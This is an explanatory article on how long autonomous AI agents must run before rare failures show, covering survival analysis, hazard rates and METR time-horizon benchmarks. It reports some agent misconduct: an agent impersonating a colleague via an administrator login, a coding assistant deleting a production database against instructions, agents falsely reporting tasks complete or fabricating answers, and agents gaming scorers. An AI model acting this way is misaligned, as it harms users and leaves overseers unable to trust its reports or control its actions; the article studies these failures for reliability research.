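# How long an autonomous agent must run before its rare failures appear

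## What counts as a failure, and how is an agent's running time measured?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. The model reads the result of each action and then picks the next. Developers now leave agents to work alone for hours or days. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark of large programming tasks, one run lasted 19 days without human intervention. Most tests are far shorter. According to *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), current benchmarks consist largely of small jobs, some taking only five to ten minutes.

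Engineers can test an aircraft part or a hard disk for only so long before they have to say how often it will fail in service, and some faults never show in a short test. Reliability engineering has a small set of mathematical tools for this problem. The tools work for agents too, but someone first has to decide which events count as failures and which measure of running time to count them against, and neither choice is obvious.

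### The agent, the run and the step

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that assembles the text the model reads, carries out its tool calls, keeps track of state and schedules checks. On each turn, the harness gives the model its instructions and the history so far, the model writes an action, and the harness executes it and adds the result to the history for the next turn.

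A step is one action and the response it gets. A run is one continuous attempt, from the instructions to the point where the agent stops, fails or reaches a cut-off. An "episode" in *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) is nearly the same as a run, and ends when the agent calls a finish command or hits its step limit.

Treating the harness as part of the agent changes the failure count. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one hand-built system of cooperating agents. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model provider cut off the coordinating model, and the harness then returned a final answer that no agent had written. No model made that mistake, but a user would still have received the answer.

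### Task failures, harmful actions and silent failures

Wang and colleagues also examine a run from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It used an administrator's login to the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not copied the repository or started the server, and its account still had the new name.

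That is a task failure, because the agent did not do what it was asked to do. It is also a harmful action, because nobody had authorised the agent to alter the user directory, and the renaming would have been wrong even if the agent had finished the job. An agent that sends a badly formed command, reads the error message and corrects itself has committed neither a task failure nor a harmful action. Wang and colleagues count this as an error from which the agent recovered.

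Task failure and harmful action do not always occur together. An agent that stops and says it cannot finish has failed at the task but harmed nobody, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts such a stop as reliable behaviour when the agent's reasoning lacks support. An agent can also break procedure while completing its task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found breaches of procedure in 27% to 78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had scored as successes.

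Harmful actions also vary greatly in severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would make an agent look more reliable than it is if it behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%.

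Agents often fail at hard, long tasks. Every system that Desai and colleagues tested in the first half of 2026 solved fewer than 30% of their tasks. Questions about rare failures are therefore usually about harmful actions, or about mistakes on work the agent normally gets right. A benchmark's success rate gives little information about either.

Both kinds of failure can be silent, meaning that nobody notices at the time. Advani studied a common form, in which the agent says the job is done but the database shows that it is not. For instance, the agent may tell a customer that the airline has paid a refund when it hasn't. This happened in 45% of failed runs on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result. Coding agents that recorded an explicit verdict on their own work marked 75.8% of their failures as successes, though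 those agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o. The telecom result suggests that failures stay silent mainly where no one else can check the result, but it comes from a single setting that also differs from the others in other ways.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that when agents' tools were deliberately broken, 6% to 26% of the affected runs ended in a confident, invented answer. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) documents 170 silent failures, in which code passed its tests but had a security flaw, across 1,030 runs of coding agents.

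*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu owns and operates. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In about 70% of cases, a person found the problem by reading the output, while the automatic checks reported nothing wrong. In one incident, an error page leaked into the text the model was reading, and the model turned it into a news item about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The log covers only one system and omits failures that no one has yet noticed.

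An agent that runs for a thousand hours with no recorded failure may still have failed without anyone noticing. If a log dates each failure by when it was discovered, a mistake from the first hour can look like one that only happens after days of running.

### One task, several clocks

One of the MirrorCode tasks is to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, without seeing the original source. Epoch AI believes a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI help. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251, and the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

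The same task therefore represents an estimated 2 to 17 weeks of human work but took 14 hours of the agent's running time. At 40 hours a week, the human estimate is 80 to 680 hours, so each hour the agent ran covered about 6 to 49 hours of human work. Failure rates differ by the same factor. At that pace, an agent that failed once per 1,000 hours of human work would fail once per 21 to 175 hours of its own running time.

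The best-known measure of agents' abilities, the time horizon of the evaluation group METR, is based on human time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this is a measure of difficulty, not of how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

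Running time can also be measured in steps or in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Desai and colleagues assembled 20 software projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and gave agents between 2 and 10 hours for each. The median run took 2,347 steps. Runs averaged 27.2 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million. Those totals include stored text that the model rereads at every step, which makes tokens an odd measure of running time. If each step adds c tokens to the history and the model rereads all of it each time, it has read about c·n²/2 tokens after n steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore quadruples the tokens, at least until the harness shortens the history.

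Step counts are flawed in a different way because a struggling agent takes more steps. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. An agent that struggles for eighty steps before failing will show one failure in eighty steps and look more reliable than an agent that fails at step twenty. Steps also differ in their consequences. The agent that renamed its account took 98 actions, and the damage came from the only two that changed anything outside the agent.

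Clock time is the natural choice when the worry is how long an agent can be left unattended. But failures per hour depend partly on hardware. If a provider serves the same model twice as fast, the agent does twice as much per hour, and its failures per hour can double with no change in its behaviour.

Many agents often run at once, so testers also count agent-hours, the total running time of all the agents. An engineer at Anthropic set 16 agents to write a C compiler together over nearly 2,000 sessions, and each hour with all of them at work came to 16 agent-hours. Running more copies adds agent-hours but doesn't make any single run longer. METR makes the same point about tasks, treating a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

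Exposure is the total time, distance or other quantity over which a failure could have occurred. Pan and colleagues insist that a count of failures without exposure is not a rate. They illustrate this with 479 occasions on which self-driving cars from four companies dropped out of autonomous mode on California roads. The companies rank differently by raw count than by events per mile. Counts of agent failures have the same problem, and nobody has agreed on which unit should take the place of miles.

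### Survival, hazard and half-life

Let T be the time at which a run first fails, on whichever clock. The survival function S(t) is the probability that a run has not failed by time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a run has not failed by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard rate, λ(t), is the probability that a run with no failure so far will fail in the next short interval, divided by the length of that interval. Suppose 1,000 runs start, 900 are still free of failure after ten hours, and 9 of those fail in the eleventh hour. The hazard rate in that hour is 9/900, or 1% per hour. The 100 runs that failed earlier are left out of the calculation because they are no longer at risk of a *first* failure.

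The same idea applies when running time is measured in steps. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps and defines the hazard at each step as the chance that a particular event happens then, given that it has not happened before. Some runs reach step 20 without the event. These runs are censored, meaning that their time to failure is known only to be longer than the run.

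Censored runs, which end before a failure, still count toward the total running time. For example, if 50 runs have an eight-hour limit and two of them fail, at hours 3 and 5, the total is 48 × 8 + 3 + 5 = 392 hours. If the hazard rate is constant, the right estimate is two failures per 392 hours, or one per 196 hours. Averaging only the two failure times would wrongly give four hours, even though 48 runs lasted eight hours without failing. The 196-hour estimate assumes that the decision to stop a run is unrelated to how close the run is to failing. An operator who stops every run that looks shaky will remove runs that were about to fail, making the estimated failure rate too low.

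A constant hazard is the simplest case and gives the formula on which much of the subject rests. To survive to time t, a run has to survive every short interval on the way. Cut t into n equal intervals. The chance of failing in each is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the intervals shrink, this product approaches

S(t) = exp(−λt)

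If an agent fails at a constant average rate of once per 1,000 hours, then λ = 0.001 per hour. The probability of no failure is exp(−0.001), or 99.9%, for a one-hour run and exp(−1), or about 37%, for a 1,000-hour run. The half-life, the time by which half of all runs have failed, is the t at which exp(−λt) = ½. This gives t = ln 2/λ, or about 693 hours. Because the failure rate is constant, a run that has lasted 900 hours has the same 0.1% chance of failing in its next hour as a run that has just begun.

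Real agents may not behave like this, because their hazard rate might fall or rise over a run. To allow for that, statisticians often fit a Weibull curve, which has one extra parameter, the shape k. A chart of success rates on short and long tasks doesn't give S(t) directly. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such a chart mixes how risk changes within a task with how tasks differ from one another, and that a falling, constant or rising hazard can produce the same curve.

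### Two senses of "rare"

People call two kinds of failure rare. One kind has the same small chance of occurring in every hour of a run. The other, usually called a late-onset failure, becomes possible only after the run has gone on for some time.

Two hypothetical agents illustrate the difference. Agent A has a constant hazard of one failure per 1,000 hours. Agent B cannot fail in its first 50 hours, then fails at a rate of one per 100 hours. The table gives the share of runs without a failure.

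| Length of run | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10 hours | 99.0% | 100% |
| 100 hours | 90.5% | 60.7% |
| 1,000 hours | 36.8% | under 0.01% |

Suppose a tester runs each agent for a total of 1,000 hours. Agent A has a 63% chance of failing at least once whether those hours are divided into a thousand one-hour runs or ten 100-hour runs, and more hours of either kind would raise that chance. This assumes that the runs cover the same variety of circumstances as real use, since a tester who keeps repeating one easy hour won't learn how the agent handles hard ones. Agent B has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in ten 100-hour runs, but no number of one-hour runs will ever show a failure.

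Real failures may not fit exactly into either category. A hazard can be small in the first hour and rise gradually, and the onset may follow the number of steps or the amount of accumulated text more closely than the hours. Greater exposure and late onset can also occur together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. It mentions that persistence gives a model more opportunities to misbehave, which is just more exposure, and that models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, which is a reason for late onset.

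A clean record in short tests cannot prove which kind of agent a tester has, and it can even be misleading. Agent A completes a thousand one-hour runs without a failure 37% of the time, and agent B always does. A tester who initially thought A and B equally likely would have to conclude from a perfect score that the agent was more likely to be B.

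## What do task-length benchmarks measure, and where do they stop?

METR's time horizon is the usual measure of how long a task an agent can handle. It measures task difficulty, and METR calculates it by comparing an agent's success rates on easy and hard tasks, without using the agent's running time. A horizon of 12 hours therefore doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for 12 hours or that it fails about once every 12 hours.

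### From human times to a horizon

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025. They timed human experts on a set of tasks, then found the task length, in human time, at which an agent succeeded half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, this was about 50 minutes. The figure for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

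METR bases most task lengths on how long people take. It hires contractors in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and try to finish as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so successful times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian studied, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

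The contractors also start each task without knowing the code. Someone who already knew it would finish sooner, so METR thinks its task lengths probably overestimate how long such work takes professionals in their everyday jobs.

The agent then attempts each task in six separate runs, each with a limit on tokens and time. An automatic scorer marks every run as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scorer.

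The last step is to fit a curve. Let p be the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. METR fits a logistic curve of p against the logarithm of t, which amounts to assuming that

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

The left side is the odds of success. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so h is the 50% horizon. The exponent β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 0.8, Zhao's illustrative value, each doubling of task length divides the odds by about 1.74. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. On a curve with β = 0.8, an agent with that horizon would succeed at 64% of 160-minute tasks and 36% of 640-minute tasks.

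The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1, or h × 4^(−1/β), which is 57 minutes in the same example. It is not a separate measurement, because h and β fix the whole curve. METR (2026) noted in January that an agent that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a *lower* 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the curve.

### What the curve leaves out

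METR's calculation counts each run as a single success or failure, regardless of how long the agent ran. An agent that takes a wrong turn in its second minute counts the same as one that ruins good work in its last minute. METR doesn't report running times because they vary so much with the provider and the harness, but it says agents are fast largely because they take fewer actions than people, often writing in one go what a programmer would build in stages.

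Long tasks also differ from short ones in more than length. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem. If an agent solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of eight-hour tasks, the longer tasks may have given it more chances to make a mistake, or they may have contained steps it could never do. We can't separate the two explanations using the curve because, as Zhao observes, horizon data never include the same task at two lengths.

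### Failures come in clumps

An agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks may have an even chance on each task, or it may always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest. METR's figures for GPT-5 are closer to the second case. On the suite METR used at the time, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

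If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every one of these tasks and its runs were independent, all six runs would have the same outcome on only 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, of them. They actually had the same outcome on about two thirds. Across 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. The share would be roughly 60% if runs were independent and the fitted curve gave the right chance of success for every task.

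Zhao cites another sign of the same clumping, from an analysis by Merlet Echavarría. Averaged over models, the task length at which four runs *all* succeed half the time was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the runs were independent, an agent would need an 84% chance of success on each run for all four to succeed half the time. On a curve with β = 0.8, it reaches 84% only on tasks about eight times shorter than its 50% horizon.

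So most of the failures that set a time horizon are failures of ability on particular tasks. An operator who gives an agent the same kind of job every day may see it succeed nearly always or hardly ever, whatever its horizon. Rare failures can also easily go unnoticed among the third of tasks that GPT-5 "always" solved. An agent that fails a task one time in ten still passes all six runs 53% of the time, and one that fails one time in a hundred does so 94% of the time.

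### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

The 50% horizon is the wrong point on the curve for someone worried about rare failures. METR has considered reporting a 99% horizon but doesn't, partly because it would need many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of method and on any broken tasks.

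The formula gives how short tasks would have to be for an agent to succeed more than 50% of the time. The table lists these task lengths at several success rates for an agent with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, using three values of β.

| Success rate | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 | β = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 320 minutes | 320 minutes | 320 minutes |
| 80% | 32 minutes | 57 minutes | 80 minutes |
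| 99% | 9 seconds | 1 minute | 3.2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.2 seconds | 3 seconds | 19 seconds |

Raising β from 0.6 to 1.0 does not affect the 50% horizon but changes the 99% horizon about twentyfold. At 99.9%, the estimated horizon can be as short as a fifth of a second, less time than a person needs for any software task. A logistic curve fitted to tasks that agents often fail provides little information about tasks they nearly always complete.

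Broken tasks make a 99% horizon even harder to measure. If one task in fifty has a faulty scorer that no solution can satisfy, even a perfect agent scores only 98% on the suite and has no 99% horizon. The same fault would barely change the 50% horizon.

METR expects the true horizon at higher reliability to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. That's a reasonable guess about the trend, but the length of that horizon is still unknown. Even if it were known, it would cover only task failures, not harmful actions.

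### The 16-hour ceiling and the new suite

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it solves. By early 2026, METR's suite had few tasks left that the best models failed. METR had already expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

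Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards. Ajeya Cotra of METR gave its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) advised against taking the 12 hours literally because the suite was nearly saturated and had few very long tasks. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

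With so few hard tasks, small decisions in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty used in fitting the curves. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. The choice of tasks matters too. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

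On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new suite with much longer tasks than the old one (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The week is presumably a 50% horizon, like METR's earlier headline figures. The pace fits the older results reasonably well, since two doublings from 12 hours make 48 hours and would take a little over seven months at that rate.

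The new suite also contains open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the researchers found none of these evaluations useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Neither task has a simple automatic check. A one-week horizon therefore describes work with checkable answers, and does not show that an agent can manage a week of work in which it must judge for itself what is worth doing.

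### How far re-analysis moves the numbers

Several statisticians and independent analysts have reanalyzed METR's older data. Their estimates of the horizons differ, but none overturns the finding that horizons have grown quickly.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for AI models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their statistical models predicted held-out results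 better than the standard method on all 12 scores they tried, but much of the gain in prediction came from older AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian's warning for newer models concerns tasks longer than those in the old suite, which ran to about 30 hours. They see no reason why these tasks should follow the same straight line. Another flat stretch could make horizons jump with little real progress, and a steep one could make them stall. Anyone extending the suite would need to check for this, and the standard fit would not show it.

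ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, looked instead at how long the tasks take humans. METR treats each task length as exact, although it may rest on a handful of attempts or on a guess. Including that uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than six, so dropping that attempt makes the task look shorter than it is, much as ignoring censored runs distorts an estimate of failure times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

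The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every variant. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor changes every horizon but not the growth rate. The growth rate would change if METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data from METR.

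An earlier analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four different growth trends to the horizons. All four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The same analysis concludes that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, though much depends on how the horizon is defined. Zhao explains that in models of this type, the 80% horizon for a task of typical difficulty can be far from the 80% horizon averaged over all tasks of the same length, some of which are unusually hard. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a new job of unknown difficulty would want the average.

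A 50% horizon is probably accurate to within a factor of two or three for models well inside the suite's range of task lengths. The 80% horizon is less certain, and horizons for higher success rates are extrapolations.

### Horizons inside the AI companies

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

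OpenAI and Google have both released figures for their own research work, and these are much lower than the benchmark horizons. OpenAI published its latest figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on 18 November. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models, a difference that a single horizon would hide.

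*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal 80% horizons with METR-style ones. For the same models, the METR-style horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the METR-style horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

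These ratios probably overstate the gap. The benchmark figures are Naam's extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and not measurements by METR. The ratios for matched models are also fairer, since the larger two ratios compare the best models anywhere with whatever the two companies were using internally.

Another objection, which Naam takes up in a reply to critics, is that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% of tasks were impossible regardless of length, the agent would have to succeed on 80/85, or 94%, of the others to reach 80% overall. With β = 0.8, that alone would shorten its 80% horizon by a factor of nearly six.

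The gap is smaller at the 50% level. If OpenAI's two figures describe the same mix of tasks, its agents succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 46% of the time on tasks of around three hours. A logistic curve through those points crosses 50% at a little over two hours. METR's figure of a working week, about 40 hours, is some 18 times longer. This calculation is rough, but the gap is still far larger than any correction in the statistical re-analyses.

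Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in the human times. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, while METR's contractors start without that familiarity, so a job that METR would list as four hours might count as one hour at OpenAI. The rest presumably comes from vague instructions, missing context and stricter judges.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could still have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, because an agent can finish some multi-day tasks and still fail one in five 12-minute tasks. An operator who plans to leave an agent unattended also needs to know how often it fails short tasks.

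### What a cut-off does to the result

Test conditions also affect the horizon. METR ran the same tasks on two software platforms, and two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the older one. Token or time limits can matter more. After each evaluation, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, because an agent that runs out before finishing looks the same in the results as one that could not do the task.

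Suppose an agent would solve 60% of eight-hour tasks with no token limit, but a third of those successes need more tokens than the tester allows. The measured success rate is then 40%, and the 50% horizon drops from above eight hours to below eight. Short tasks rarely reach the limit, so their success rates barely change. The fitted curve becomes steeper, and the tester may mistake running out of tokens for trouble with long tasks.

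A larger token budget also adds fewer steps than its size suggests, because the agent rereads its history at each step, which makes total tokens grow with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history and the budget counts all the rereading, 2.5 million tokens allow about 70 steps and 50 million allow about 315, so a budget 20 times larger makes the run only about 4.5 times longer. A harness that shortens the history gets more steps from the same budget, so two testers with identical limits may run their agents for very different lengths of time.

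To measure ability, testers can raise the token limit until extra tokens stop producing extra successes, but that limit may still be too low for finding rare failures. An agent that takes 40 minutes to solve a task that takes a person eight hours gives the tester only 40 minutes of running time. Even a suite of tasks that take people a week may produce few week-long runs, and it can't show what an agent would have done after its run ended.

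## Does the risk of failure fall, hold steady or rise as tasks get longer?

An agent that usually finishes an eight-hour task may usually fail a sixteen-hour one, even if the longer task is two eight-hour jobs in a row. One explanation is that each hour of work adds some risk of failure. Several researchers have applied survival analysis, the mathematics of S(t) and the hazard rate, to METR's data to find out whether that risk stays the same from hour to hour.

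In all of this work, t is the time a person needs to do the task, and S(t) is the agent's success rate on tasks of that length. The hazard is therefore the risk of failure per hour of human work, not per hour that the agent runs.

### A half-life for agents

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard. His argument starts with a task made up of N equally long subtasks, all of which the agent must get right. If its chance of getting each one right is q, whatever happened on the others, its chance of completing the task is q to the power N. With ten-minute subtasks and q = 98%, the agent completes 89% of one-hour tasks, 38% of eight-hour tasks and 14% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its half-life is about 5.7 hours of human work.

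Ord's model allows subtasks of different lengths and requires only that the same amount of human work always carries the same risk of failure. One 60-minute task is therefore as risky as six 10-minute tasks combined. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's newer suite, the gap would be just under two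 years.

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and compared them by eye with METR's logistic curves. The exponential fit the results better for some agents and worse for others. He judged the overall fit about equal, and preferred the exponential because it has one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. With the same 50% horizon, a constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error. Ord asked for a formal comparison of the two curves.

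He also took the fit as indirect evidence that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes, since in a chain of subtasks one failure ruins the whole task. People seemed to do better. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. If their hazard were constant, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

Another version of the essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), adds that halving the hazard at every length doubles the horizon at every success rate. This is true only when the hazard is constant, though the essay applies it to any survival curve. If the hazard falls with task length, halving it more than doubles the horizons. METR had found that the 50% and 80% horizons were doubling every 212 and 213 days, respectively. If each model's hazard is constant across task lengths, the hazard has halved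 about every seven months as new models were released.

### Letting the hazard change

Gus Hamilton (2026) thought a constant hazard implausible. People, for instance, are much more likely to die in infancy than in the decades that follow. In January, he refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T50)^k)

T50 is the 50% horizon, and at t = T50 the success rate is 0.5 whatever the value of k. The shape k controls how the hazard changes. Working the hazard out from S(t) gives

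λ(t) = (ln 2 × k/T50) × (t/T50)^(k − 1)

If k = 1, the last factor is always 1, and the curve is Ord's exponential. As t grows, the hazard falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. At k = 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time t doubles.

Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model and for people. The leading models had values between about 0.6 and 0.9, and people had about 0.37. The human value fits the results Ord had noticed, since it predicts that a 50% success rate at 1.5 hours falls to 22% at 12 hours.

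Within two weeks, Ord changed his mind and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter, k, always fits at least as well. He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model.

The table shows how much k matters for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The last column uses METR's logistic curve, with its slope chosen to match the 80% horizon of the Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

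| | Weibull, k = 1 | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 | Logistic, β = 0.73 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 69 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 93% | 84% | 74% | 84% |
| Success on 20-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 41% | 38% |
| Success on 100-hour tasks | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 16% |

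For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means more successes on long tasks and more failures on short ones. Lowering k from 1 to 0.6 raises the success rate on 20-hour tasks from 25% to 35%, but it cuts the 99% horizon from 9 minutes to 31 seconds. A falling hazard is therefore worse than a constant one for someone who needs high reliability.

Hamilton did find it reassuring. He suggested that agents get better as they work, and that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later. He also found no sign that k changes as models improve. Models had improved because their hazard fell at every length, which fits METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons were growing at the same pace. Ord was puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. That pattern should mean an unusually low k, yet Hamilton's estimate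 of k for the model was similar to his estimates for others. Ord suspected that the data for any one model were too noisy.

### Two curves that fit equally well

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve, which has the same number of adjustable parameters. The Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for the other seven. A combined analysis of all the models slightly favoured the logistic.

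METR ran a different test in March, leaving out one family of related tasks at a time, fitting each type of curve to the remaining tasks, and using it to predict the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, and the Weibull did about as well as METR's usual logistic. For Claude Opus 4.6, after an adjustment for noise in the human times, the usual logistic gave a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. The Weibull gave 6 hours 49 minutes and 1 hour 14 minutes.

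The two types of curve have almost the same shape at success rates between about 20% and 80%, where most of the informative data lie. In the table, the Weibull with k = 0.6 and the logistic both give 84% success on one-hour tasks and differ by three percentage points on 20-hour tasks. A good fit in this range is therefore weak evidence for either curve outside it.

Failures on very short tasks can also distort the fit. A logistic curve puts success on these tasks very close to 100%, so even a few failures make the whole curve shallower. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

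Both curves may have the wrong shape. If difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, as Nguyen and Fithian found, the hazard is close to zero over that stretch and higher afterwards. A Weibull curve with k below 1 can't fit that pattern, because its hazard only falls.

### How far apart are the tails?

The curves differ most for tasks that are much shorter or much longer than the 50% horizon. Hamilton gives the Weibull horizon as 10 times shorter than the logistic one for 99.9% success, then as 100 times shorter, also for 99.9%, so at least one of the percentages must be a misprint. Ord gives a 20-fold gap for the 99% horizon, which suggests that Hamilton meant 99% for the first figure and 99.9% for the second.

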